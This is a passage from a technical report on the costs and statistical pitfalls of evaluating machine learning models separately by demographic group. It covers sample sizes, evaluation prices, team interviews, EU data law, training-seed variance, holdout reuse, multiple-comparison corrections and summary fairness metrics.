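The formula for the standard error can be turned round to give the sample size. To measure an accuracy near *p* to within a margin *e*, at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

people. For an accuracy near 0.90 and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 865 people. That is for one group. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 intersectional groups, so a report on all of them needs about 34,600 people if the groups are equal in size. A margin of 1 point would take about 138,000.

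Even with 865 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 2.8 points, so the report could not reliably detect a gap of 2 points.

The evaluator needs even more people when the base metric applies only to some of them. For example, the true positive rate of a disease test is measured only on people who have the disease. If a tenth of each group is ill, the evaluator has to test 8,650 people per group to find 865 who are ill, or 346,000 people for 40 groups. Most of this extra testing can be avoided if the evaluator can select patients by diagnosis instead of drawing people at random.

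Groups are also rarely equal in size. Group D in the running example made up 2.5% of the test set and had an accuracy of 0.80. At that accuracy, a margin of error of 2 points requires 1,537 people from D, and the developer would have to test about 61,500 people drawn at random to get that many. Recruiting people from D deliberately is much cheaper, but the developer then has to reweight the groups to their real proportions before calculating an overall accuracy.

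A developer may not need this much precision. By the same formula, a margin of 10 points requires only about 35 people per group, or 1,400 for 40 groups, although the formula is unreliable for samples that small. That would be enough to notice failures as large as those in Gender Shades. The evaluator should therefore first decide how large a gap would change the release decision, then calculate the sample size from that.

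### What the developer pays once, and what each candidate costs

Much of this work needs to be done only once. The same groups, metrics, recruited participants and group labels can be reused for every candidate model. The outcome labels can also be reused if each test case has a fixed correct answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person.

Once the labels are available, splitting the results by group takes almost no extra computation. The evaluation program already compares each output with the correct answer, so it only has to average the results within each group as well as over everyone. An ordinary laptop can do this for 40 groups in a moment.

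Other costs recur with each candidate model. Suppose the developer tries 200 combinations of hyperparameters and saves 10 checkpoints of each, for a total of 2,000 candidates. Running all of them on 34,600 test cases produces 69.2 million outputs. A small image classifier that handles 1,000 pictures a second would finish in about 19 hours, which is inconvenient but manageable. A language model that costs one cent per answer would cost $346 per candidate and $692,000 for all of them. With a test set of 2,000 cases, as in the running example, the total would be $40,000.

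Grading can cost far more than running the model. Kawano and colleagues distinguish tasks with a known answer, which a program can grade, from open-ended tasks such as answering a medical question at length, where the most trusted grades often come from people. Every candidate writes its own answers, so one candidate's grades can't be reused for the next. If a person needs two minutes per answer, grading one candidate's 34,600 answers takes about 1,150 hours, or more than half a year of full-time work. Using another language model as the grader is much cheaper, but somebody then has to check that it does not make more mistakes on some groups' answers than on others'.

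Finally, someone has to read the results. With 40 groups and 3 base metrics, each candidate produces 120 numbers, and 2,000 candidates produce

40 × 3 × 200 × 10 = 240,000 numbers.

At ten minutes per candidate, reading the reports would take 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. The reader would also have to compare the candidates, and one that does better for young women may do worse for old men. Faster computers do not speed up the reading or comparing, so developers want a summary metric that reduces the 120 numbers to one.

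### Current prices for language models

The often-quoted cost of testing a language model comes from HELM, a large collection of tests that Stanford University released in 2022. Kawano and colleagues put it at up to $9,337 for a single model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives $85 to $10,926 per model, based on HELM's own accounts, and roughly $100,000 for all 30.

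More recent prices cover an even wider range. Most of the figures below come from Hugging Face, and each is the price of running one model or agent through one test. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by browsing the web.

| Test | What it involves | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | 42 sets of language tasks | $85 to $10,926 |
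| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service for an airline | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | General tasks for an assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

In 2026 The Decoder reported that one full run of the Intelligence Index, a set of ability tests from the company Artificial Analysis, cost $9,940 for the model Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8. Such totals depend partly on how cached input is counted, because providers usually charge less for text that a model has recently processed. Artificial Analysis (2026) began reporting the effect of cached input on cost in June 2026. A thorough test of a leading model cost about as much in 2026 as in 2022. The price of a given level of ability has fallen, but the best models now do much more work on each task.

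These prices cover only running and grading a large, varied set of tasks, which is one part of producing a full report by group. Most are what outsiders pay. A developer that runs its own model pays for computer time instead, probably less.

Agents are expensive to test because each task takes many steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) describes 21,730 agent runs across 9 models and 9 tests, which cost about $40,000 in total, or about $1.84 per run. At that price, running one candidate once on each of 34,600 test cases would cost nearly $64,000. Results also vary by chance from run to run, and Hugging Face estimates that repeating each of the leaderboard's runs eight times would bring the total to about $320,000.

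PaperBench shows how much the choice of grader affects the cost of an evaluation. Running the agent on all 20 papers costs about $8,000. Grading the results with a small language model adds $1,320, or $66 per paper. Grading with a larger model costs about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for the set, roughly twice the cost of running the agent.

Running a standard set of tests on a small model's checkpoints may cost more than training the model did, according to work that Hugging Face cites. Researchers released 154 checkpoints of each of the 16 Pythia language models so that others could study how models change during training. That makes 2,464 candidates, not far from the 2,000 in the example above. Some much cheaper tests rank models in nearly the same order, and one of them replaces 14,000 questions with 100. But 100 questions spread over 40 groups would leave two or three for each.

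### What development teams report

Teams face difficulties besides money. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, followed by a survey of 267 practitioners. Most interviewees said their teams had no fairness metrics to track. Only 26% of survey respondents, about 70 people, were asked about this. Of those, 23% said it was "very" or "extremely" accurate that their team had such metrics, and 20% said the same of automated fairness tests.

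Teams often learned about problems from customers or the press. In the survey, 51% of respondents strongly agreed that their teams often found serious issues only after release, despite running user studies. One interviewee who worked on chatbots said a study had room for only eight or ten participants at a time, too few to represent everybody. Among respondents who said their team had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected there were some.

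Many teams did not know which groups their users belonged to, or had demographic figures only for a whole region or school. A team that built hiring software tried a tool that guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided it was too unreliable to use. Figures for a school may also mislead. One interviewee pointed out that the product might be used only in classes for gifted pupils, whose make-up could differ from the school's.

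Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, watched teams try to design a disaggregated evaluation. They worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, using a process adapted from Barocas's paper. Seven of the teams completed two 90-minute workshops, two to six weeks apart. The researchers encouraged them to continue the design on their own between workshops, but none of the seven had discussed it by the second one.

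Choosing a metric was easy for teams with a standard one, such as the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong, but most teams had none. A team that built a text prediction feature normally measured how often users accepted its suggestions, but doubted that this would reveal harm to anyone. The choice had already caused a dispute in a team that built fraud detection software, where the fraud specialists wanted a strict model and the business side did not want it to flag nearly every customer. A team member said the argument "came close to becoming a literal fight", and the team eventually gave in to the business side. The people whose payments the software might wrongly block had no part in the discussion.

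Privacy rules kept several teams from getting group labels. Their companies restricted the collection of personal data, and some had agreements with customers that would have required changes to their systems or policies. Some teams considered asking colleagues to volunteer data instead, but this produces a test set of people who write and talk like the developers, and the product probably already works best for them.

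The teams also had to decide which groups to test first, since they had listed far more than one evaluation could cover. They wanted to start with the groups at risk of the worst harm but had no good way to measure it. In practice they used other criteria:

- Ease was one. Three of the seven teams talked about starting with gaps that they could close easily. One of them mentioned speakers of British English, who are unlikely to be the people a language product serves worst.
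- Teams also considered publicity and asked which failures might spread on social media or make a headline. This favours groups who can make themselves heard.
- The market mattered as well. Companies ranked languages and countries by business opportunity and released products in that order, so the groups that mattered most to sales tended to get attention first.

A lack of time and money added to these difficulties. One product manager said "the gas pedal is to the metal" to describe the pressure to release in more languages faster, and said the team had no budget for additional testing that needed new data or labels. Participants wanted their companies to supply a common list of groups and a shared store of test data. The company would then pay once for some of the work that each team now pays for separately, although a single list might not suit every product and country.

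These studies are good evidence of what obstacles exist but weaker evidence of how common they are. Holstein and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and approached teams whose products had already had bad press, so their interviewees were probably more motivated than most, and less motivated teams are unlikely to do more testing. Most of the teams in Madaio and colleagues' study worked on language products. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft co-wrote both studies and the paper with Barocas, so the three are not independent. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show how teams that build on today's large models handle the problem.

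### What the law allows

Some of the privacy obstacles are legal. Illinois's biometric data law has led to many lawsuits over how companies collect residents' face images. Holstein and colleagues found that federal law and school policies typically prevent makers of software for American schools from collecting individual pupils' demographic data.

European data protection law generally requires a company to have explicit consent or another specific legal ground before it records "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not special categories, so a company can record them under the ordinary rules. The original AI Act provided a legal ground for using special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems.

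The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extends that permission to the providers of all other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them. The regulation, which also postponed the high-risk duties, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the privacy association IAPP. The European Union gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits. The law may not class such software as high-risk, but it could still keep some groups from getting services.

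The permission is narrow. The processing has to be strictly necessary to find or correct biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The company also has to meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
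- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for this kind of restraint in January 2026, when they recommended a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) stresses that the new permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias. A company outside the high-risk category may therefore collect ethnic data for a report by group if it can show the need, but it does not have to.

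Two of the conditions could make repeated evaluation harder. If a company deletes its group labels after correcting a bias, it will have to collect them again to check whether the next version has the same problem. And if no other party may see the data, an outside evaluator may have to gather its own. Using data from volunteers who give explicit consent can avoid both problems, but this is the most expensive kind of dataset.

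### When the model changes after release

The work of reporting continues after the developer releases the product. Developers retrain models on newer data, suppliers replace the software inside them, and the people who use them change. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a hypothetical credit model that passes its fairness check at launch and is retrained by the lender six months later. Overall accuracy stays the same, so the lender's usual monitoring raises no alarm, but the gap in approvals between groups has grown beyond the level that would have stopped the release.

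Narla tested a monitor designed to catch this. It calculates the difference in positive prediction rates between groups at regular intervals, adds up any excess over a set limit, and raises an alert when the total grows too large. This lets it detect a small but persistent excess that a single check might miss. The monitor takes much less work than a full report because it needs no outcome labels, but it still needs group labels and does not measure accuracy. Narla simulated the change in the model, so the test shows that the monitor can detect a growing gap but does not measure how often gaps grow in real products.

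Under European law, a large enough update could also require some developers to document performance by group for the first time. According to Orrick, most high-risk systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless someone substantially modifies them after that date.

The work needed to repeat an evaluation depends on what has changed. If only the model has changed, the developer can reuse the test cases and labels, but has to run the model, grade any open-ended answers and read the results again. If the users have also changed, the old test set no longer represents them, and the developer has to start again from recruitment.

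## Why group results change between training runs and with repeated testing

Even if a developer could get a full report on every candidate model with no effort, two problems would remain. Training the same model again can change the gaps between groups. And if the developer keeps using the same held-out people to choose between candidates, the selected model will look better than it is.

### How far the gap moves

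Before training a neural network, the software gives it random starting values, a step called initialisation. It also shuffles the training data before each epoch, or pass through the data. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so two runs with different seeds produce different models even when everything else is the same.

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured how randomness in training affects the gap in results between women and men. Two tasks used California census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 (195,665 people) and whether they had a job (378,817 people). The third was to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling (202,599 pictures). The networks were small, with one hidden layer of 64 units, and for the photographs they used features that a larger network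 had extracted. Each condition had 50 runs of 300 epochs.

For overall performance they used F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of the model's positive predictions that are right. For the gap they used "average odds", which is the average of the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates:

AO = (|TPR difference| + |FPR difference|) / 2

F1 barely changed from run to run, but the gap between groups varied much more. Three published methods for reducing the gap did not remove this variation, so a single lucky run could make the worse of two methods look better.

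The gap also changed within each run. Accuracy had settled by epoch 100, but the gap kept changing sharply from one epoch to the next, even when Ganesh and colleagues let one run continue for 3,000 epochs. A developer who stops at epoch 290 instead of 300 could therefore report a noticeably different gap for a model with the same overall accuracy.

### Why the order of the data matters

To find the cause, Ganesh and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time. In one set of 50 runs, they changed the initialisation and kept the data order fixed, and in another set they did the reverse. They then used correlation to check whether the gap rose and fell at the same epochs in different runs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gap's movements matched across runs, and 0 that they were unrelated.

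| Task | Same order, different initialisation | Same initialisation, different order |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Smiling | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Income, with 30% dropout | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Dropout, in the last row, randomly switches off part of the network during training. With or without dropout, runs that saw the data in the same order had similar gaps at each epoch, even when their initial weights differed.

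A network learns in small steps, each based on a batch of examples, and the latest steps have the most influence on the gap between groups. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints from different runs and epochs and trained them all further on the same batches of 128 examples. After one epoch (1,070 batches), the models had nearly the same gap.

The latest batches affect predictions most for people who are rare in the training data. Women earning more than $50,000 were the smallest of the four combinations of sex and income, and the share whose predicted class changed at least once in the later epochs was almost twice that of any other combination. The model was also less certain about them, probably because it had few examples, so a small update could change their predicted class. The true positive rate for women is calculated only from these high earners, so changes in their predictions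 affect the gap.

Developers can deliberately change the gap between groups by training a model for one more epoch with the data in a chosen order. Ganesh and colleagues did this with models that had finished training, arranging the same data so that the last batches had a chosen ratio of high-earning to low-earning women. Equal numbers reduced the gap about as much as the published methods did. A ratio of one high earner to three low earners made the gap larger than it was after ordinary training. Overall accuracy changed little in either case, so someone could use this method to widen a gap without it showing in the overall score.

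Ganesh and colleagues used the validation set to pick the best and worst data orders from an earlier run. Those orders then moved the gap in the expected direction on the separate test set, which shows that the swings are not only due to chance in which cases are tested.

### One run in place of fifty

Training a large model 50 times is rarely practical, so Ganesh and colleagues propose estimating the variation from a single run. If the most recent data order largely determines the gap between groups, and the software reshuffles the data at every epoch, then the gap should vary about as much across the later epochs of one run as across the final epochs of many runs. The developer waits until accuracy has settled, measures the gap at each later checkpoint, and reports how much it varies.

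They compared the gaps from 200 separate runs with the gaps at epochs 100 to 300 of a single run. The share of gaps below any given size differed by at most 7 percentage points between the two sets. Using 50 checkpoints from one run instead of the final checkpoints of 50 runs cuts training compute by a factor of 50. The developer still has to evaluate 50 models, which is cheap for a census classifier but not for a chatbot whose answers people grade.

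Substituting checkpoints from one run for separate runs has only been shown to work in a narrow setting. The networks were small, there were only two groups, and Ganesh and colleagues divided the data into training and test sets only once. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) cites research in which a different division of the data, or different hyperparameters, also changed group results, and one run cannot reveal that variation. The method also needs a long stretch of epochs after the model has settled. Some developers train for only one epoch. Others reduce the learning rate towards zero, which would make late checkpoints more alike than separate runs.

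*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) provides some support from larger models. The researchers trained twenty language models with a billion parameters each, ten with different data orders and ten with different initialisations. Benchmarks whose scores varied most between the last checkpoints of one run also varied most between runs. The spread within a run accounted for 86% of the differences between benchmarks in noise from data order, and 82% of the differences in noise from initialisation. This helps a developer tell which scores are noisy, but it does not show that the spread within a run is as large as the spread between runs. The study also measured overall scores, not scores by group.

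### Larger and newer models

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) ran the most direct test on a recent model in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a speech recogniser built around a two-billion-parameter language model, using 460 hours of recordings of people reading aloud. They repeated the training with six seeds. For comparison, they also varied how much the system compressed the audio, a design choice they expected to affect the speakers it already served worst.

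The main measure was the difference between the highest and lowest word error rates of any ethnic group, divided by the overall rate. Across three seeds and three levels of compression, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3%. For gaps by age and gender, however, compression accounted for about 90%.

The usual margin of error did not account for most of this variation. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the word error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six seeds, but the 95% interval from a single run was 1.76 points wide. That interval, like those in the running example, accounts for chance in who is in the test set but not for randomness in training.

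Ordinary validation would not have exposed the problem either. On held-out recordings of the same kind as the training data, error rates differed by 0.04 points between seeds. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest.

All the runs began from the same weights, so initialisation could not have caused the differences. With dropout switched off, 78% of the spread in the ethnicity gap remained. This is consistent with data order being the main cause, although Ginjala and colleagues did not control for small differences in how the hardware adds up numbers. With 960 hours of more varied data, the seed mattered more than compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. Training for three epochs instead of one did not help.

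By one estimate, two systems trained once each on 460 hours need to differ by more than 0.30 in the ethnicity gap before the difference exceeds what the random seed alone could produce. This estimate is rough because it comes from only six runs, and it applies only to this setup.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 training runs of language models with up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but gender bias scores varied widely. They suspect that the bias benchmarks were too small or had poor questions. If they are right, the developer needs a better test more than another training run. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), however, overall accuracy also varied, by 7.7 percentage points between runs of one model adapted to Greek.

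Some simpler models hardly vary between runs. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran a procedure based on logistic regression with 20 seeds and got the same results by gender and residency every time. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, explains that this kind of model has a single best solution, which every run reaches, while a neural network can settle on many. Jordan also cites studies that disagree about whether data order or initialisation causes more variation. Those studies looked at accuracy and individual predictions, not group gaps, but their disagreement is a reason not to assume that data order always has the larger effect.

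Because group results vary between training runs, a report on one released model may not hold for the next version, and comparing one run of each of two training methods may reveal little about which method is fairer. This variation does not make the report wrong about the released model, which stays the same when the developer trains another.

Decisions about individuals can also vary between models when group results look steady. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes cases where models trained on different samples of the data disagree so much about a person that the decision is effectively arbitrary. It proposes combining several models and declining to decide when they disagree. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), the paper on which that work is based, found the problem so common that it questions how useful fairness metrics are in practice.

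### Better models and luckier ones

When one training run scores higher than another, its model may be better, or it may have happened to get more of those particular test cases right. To find out which, Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on 10,000 test pictures. Jordan then split the pictures in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other, so nearly all of their advantage on the first half was luck.

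Jordan found two exceptions. One was an unstable way of adapting the language model BERT-Large, where some runs really were much worse. The other was test data that differed from the training data. When Jordan took models trained on photographs and tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object, the real differences between runs were about seven times as large as on photographs. The speech recogniser showed the same pattern. Real differences between runs may also be larger for a group that barely appears in the training data, although Jordan did not test groups of people.

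*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared accuracy by skin type across ten skin-condition classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their final training stage. Accuracy varied more from classifier to classifier within skin types than overall, but chance alone would produce this pattern because each type has fewer images. The researchers therefore shuffled the skin-type labels and measured how much accuracy varied in random sets of the same sizes. Of the four types they tested this way, only one, which had 798 images, varied more than chance would easily explain.

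### The best of 100 candidates

Luck becomes a bigger problem when the developer uses a small group to choose a model. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true accuracy of 0.80 on group D, and the developer tests each on 50 people from D. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. If the candidates' errors were independent, as if each had its own 50 people, the best measured accuracy would be roughly 0.93.

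The usual 95% interval around 0.93 runs from about 0.86 to 1.00, which excludes the true value. The selected candidate's accuracy would fall back to about 0.80 on new people. The same selection among candidates with a true accuracy of 0.92 on the 1,200 people in group A would raise the measured accuracy by only about 2 points.

In practice, all the candidates are tested on the same 50 people and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose every candidate gets 35 easy cases right and 5 hard ones wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 10 right. The average score is still 0.80, but luck now affects only 10 cases, and the best of 100 candidates scores about 0.875. If all the candidates made exactly the same mistakes, they would all score the same, and picking the best would not raise the result.

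Jordan derives a formula for how much scores vary between runs on the same test set. For a well-trained model that sorts cases into two classes, the variance is approximately

error rate / (2n)

where *n* is the number of test cases. With an error rate of 0.20 and 50 people, this is 0.002, or a typical difference of 4.5 points instead of 5.7. The rest of the chance error depends on whether these 50 people happen to be easy or hard cases. It raises or lowers every candidate's score together, so it does not affect which one wins.

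On that basis, the best of 100 would score roughly 0.90. The formula applies to candidates that differ only by seed, and checkpoints from a single run would probably share even more errors. But a false gain of 10 points is still enough to make a poor result for group D look acceptable. The same noise affects developers who tune on the worst group's accuracy, and chance differences between groups also raise summary metrics.

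### When each result shapes the next model

If the developer fixes all the candidates before testing any of them, allowing for the number of comparisons is straightforward. For *k* candidates and *n* test cases, the chance that any accuracy is wrong by more than *ε* is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

With 100 candidates and 2,000 people, we can be 95% confident that all the measured accuracies are within about 4.6 points of their true values. With only the 50 people in group D, the margin is 29 points.

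Developers usually look at a score on held-out data, change the model and test again, so each new candidate depends on earlier results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this invalidates the usual guarantee about how closely a held-out score matches performance on new data. The model gradually comes to fit quirks of the held-out data even though it never trains on them directly, a problem called adaptive overfitting.

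In an extreme case, someone submits 100 sets of random answers to a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions and sees only the total score for each. The best set will score about 54% by luck. The person then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half and takes a majority vote across all 100 sets. The combined answers will score about 60% on the same test, but still only 50% on new questions. A developer who combines every change that raised the validation score may unintentionally be doing something similar.

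### Protecting the held-out data

The simplest protection is to keep the test set untouched until the developer has chosen a model. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, similarly shows competitors their scores on one part of the test data while they work and uses the other part for the final ranking.

Splitting data between validation and testing is difficult for small groups. If a developer divides 50 people from group D equally between the two, the margin of error in each half is about 16 percentage points either way. The test half also works only once, because if the developer changes the model in response to group D's result, a second test on the same people is no longer independent.

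The reusable holdout, from Dwork and colleagues, lets a developer ask many questions of the same data while learning very little from each answer. Software keeps the held-out data hidden and handles each question as follows:

1. The developer measures something on the training data, such as a model's accuracy for group D.
2. The software makes the same measurement on the held-out data and compares the two.
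3. If they are close, the software confirms only that the training figure holds up.
4. If they are far apart, the software gives the developer a figure with random noise added.

The noise limits how much any one person's data can affect the answers, so the developer cannot tune the model to particular people. In theory, the number of questions the developer can ask grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the training and held-out results disagree only a limited number of times. This suits models that perform about equally well on both sets, but the results for a large network that had memorised its training data would disagree almost every time.

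The Ladder (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a scoring method designed for competitions, announces a new score only when a candidate clearly beats the previous best. Suppose the best error rate so far is 0.20 and the required improvement is 0.01. If the next candidate has an error rate of 0.196, the software repeats 0.20. If the one after that reaches 0.187, the software rounds it and announces 0.19. The developer therefore never sees the small changes that are most likely to be luck.

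Blum and Hardt prove that the announced score stays close to the true error rate of the best candidate, however the developer chooses what to try next. But the guarantee is weak for small samples. For 100 candidates, their formula allows an error of about 26 percentage points with 2,000 people and more than 90 with 50 people. These are worst-case limits, and the method may do much better in practice, but they are too loose to be useful for group D. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when several people query the same test set through separate accounts, the test set size needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

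*Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) applies similar ideas to training a model for many groups. Its method repeatedly looks for a group that another available model would serve better, and corrects the predictions for that group. Because the method uses the same sample every time, it could correct for chance results, so it adds noise to each comparison. This improves the theoretical guarantee, but the guaranteed margin is still inversely proportional to the group's share of the data, so it would be 24 times as wide for group D as for group A.

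Adaptive overfitting may be less common in practice than these examples suggest. Blum and Hardt found little of it in real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The errors in the public scores were mostly within the range expected by chance, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. But Blum and Hardt also mention many posts on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores, and Kaggle limits how often people can submit. A competition that ranks entries by one overall score also does not show how reliable the scores for a group of 50 people would be after hundreds of attempts.

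### False alarms from testing many groups

A single full report can also mislead because it makes many comparisons. Suppose a developer compares 40 groups with the rest of the population and flags any gap that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If the model does equally well for every group, the developer should expect two false alarms. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 87%. With three base metrics per group, the expected number of false alarms rises to six.

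The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 40 groups, a gap counts as significant only if one at least that large would occur by chance less than 0.125% of the time. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but makes real gaps harder to find. A test that had an 80% chance of detecting a particular gap would have about a 34% chance after the correction. Getting back to 80% would take roughly twice as many people.

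The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged gaps instead of trying to prevent any. The developer calculates a p-value for each gap, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large by chance if there were no real difference. The developer then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is its rank times 5%, divided by the number of comparisons. The developer finds the last p-value that falls below its limit and flags that gap and all those ranked before it.

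In the running example, comparing groups B, C and D with group A gives these results:

| Group | Gap from A | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 points | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| C | 4 points | 0.069 | 0.033 |
| B | 2 points | 0.20 | 0.050 |

D's gap passes the usual 5% threshold on its own, but no gap passes it after either correction. If the developer had decided beforehand to check only D, no correction would be needed, so it helps to name the main comparisons before looking at the results. Ginjala and colleagues, for example, chose the ethnicity gap as their main measure in advance.

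A gap that is not significant after correction may still be real. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) report an example using simulated patients and 16 diseases. The gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points, but it was not significant for any disease after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They estimate that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more, so the result does not show that the model treated the age groups equally.

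The number of people in each group also affected which gaps were statistically significant. The gap between racial groups averaged 27 points and was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases, while a smaller gap of 19 points by access to food was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine patients with the disease, compared with 123 in the smaller of the two food-access groups. A developer who followed up only the significant results would give the racial gap a lower priority even though it was larger.

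Roy and colleagues therefore recommend printing, next to each result, the smallest gap that the test could reliably detect. For group D compared with group A, that is about 16 points before any correction for multiple comparisons. The developer could then see that the test was too small to show whether a 12-point gap was real, and recruit more people from group D.

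## Single numbers that summarise differences between groups

Full reports on hundreds of candidate models would be too much to read, and Lum and colleagues show that even three models are hard to compare. They plot the accuracy of three hypothetical spam filters by the writer's age and language. It is hard to tell from the charts which filter's accuracy varies least across age groups, or whether any filter's accuracy varies more by language than by age.

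Many developers use a program called a tuner, which tries different hyperparameter settings and keeps the combination with the best score. Fairlearn's *Assessment*, a guide to Microsoft's open-source fairness toolkit, explains that tuners generally work with a single number. A developer who wants tuning to take groups into account therefore has to combine the groups' results into one number first, and the toolkit includes a function for this.

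A summary metric combines the differences in a model's performance between groups into a single number. Developers use summary metrics partly to decide whether these gaps are large enough to need fixing. But the usual metrics exaggerate the gaps, and all of them leave out information that could change which model developers choose.

### The main metrics and their formulas

*Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2024) breaks the design of a summary metric into four choices: the base metric, which groups to compare, whether to compare them by a difference or a ratio, and how to reduce the comparisons to one value, for example by taking the largest.

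The table lists the metrics that Lum and colleagues found in research papers and software, plus the variance, which they added. *Yₖ* is the measured accuracy of group *k*, *K* is the number of groups and *Ȳ* is the average of the group accuracies. The last column shows each metric's value for groups A to D in the running example, whose accuracies are 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80.

| Summary metric | Formula | Running example |
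|---|---|---|
| Max-min difference | max Yₖ − min Yₖ | 0.12 |
| Max-min ratio | max Yₖ / min Yₖ | 1.15 |
| Largest deviation from the mean | max ∣Yₖ − Ȳ∣ | 0.075 |
| Mean absolute deviation | (1/K) Σ ∣Yₖ − Ȳ∣ | 0.0375 |
| Variance | Σ (Yₖ − Ȳ)² / (K − 1) | 0.00277 |
| Generalised entropy index (α = 2) | Σ [(Yₖ/Ȳ)^α − 1] / (Kα(α − 1)) | 0.00136 |

The average here is 0.875, lower than the overall accuracy of 0.907, because each group counts equally however many people it has.

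The first two metrics use only the best and worst groups. If B and C also fell to 0.80, the max-min difference would still be 0.12, but the mean absolute deviation would rise from 0.0375 to 0.045. Variance is harder to interpret because its units are squared. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.053, so the groups typically lie about 5 points from their average.

The generalised entropy index comes from research on income inequality. It measures differences relative to the average, and the developer sets a parameter, α, to choose which part of the range affects the result most. Setting α to 1 gives the Theil index.

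Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, show that several of these metrics belong to one family, the generalised mean. For values *v₁* to *vₙ*, it is

M = ( (1/n) Σ vᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

The larger *p* is, the more the largest values affect the result. For the four groups' distances from the average, *p* = 1 gives the mean absolute deviation of 0.0375, *p* = 2 gives 0.046, and an infinitely large *p* gives the largest deviation, 0.075. Choosing between these metrics therefore means deciding how much more one large gap matters than several small ones. Han and colleagues recommend that researchers state which metric they used and why, and report the size of each group.

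The choice of base metric can change the result just as much. Using error rates instead of accuracy raises the max-min ratio from 1.15 to 2.5, because the model is wrong for 20% of group D and 8% of group A.

### Which toolkits calculate them

When Lum and colleagues surveyed fairness software in 2022, most tools could compare only two groups. Several current toolkits can summarise more:

- Fairlearn calculates the max-min difference, the ratio of the lowest result to the highest, the largest deviation from the overall result, and the highest and lowest group results. It can now attach an uncertainty interval to each, which it could not do at the time of the survey.
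- AIF360, from IBM, offers the generalised entropy index, the Theil index and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. Most of its differences and ratios still compare one "privileged" group with one "unprivileged" group.
- FairBench, the library that Krasanakis and Papadopoulos built, reports many summaries side by side. According to FairBench's *Full reports*, they include the maximum difference, the maximum relative difference, the Gini coefficient and twice the standard deviation.
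- LinkedIn's LiFT provides several inequality measures from economics, which *Dataset-level Fairness Metrics* describes.

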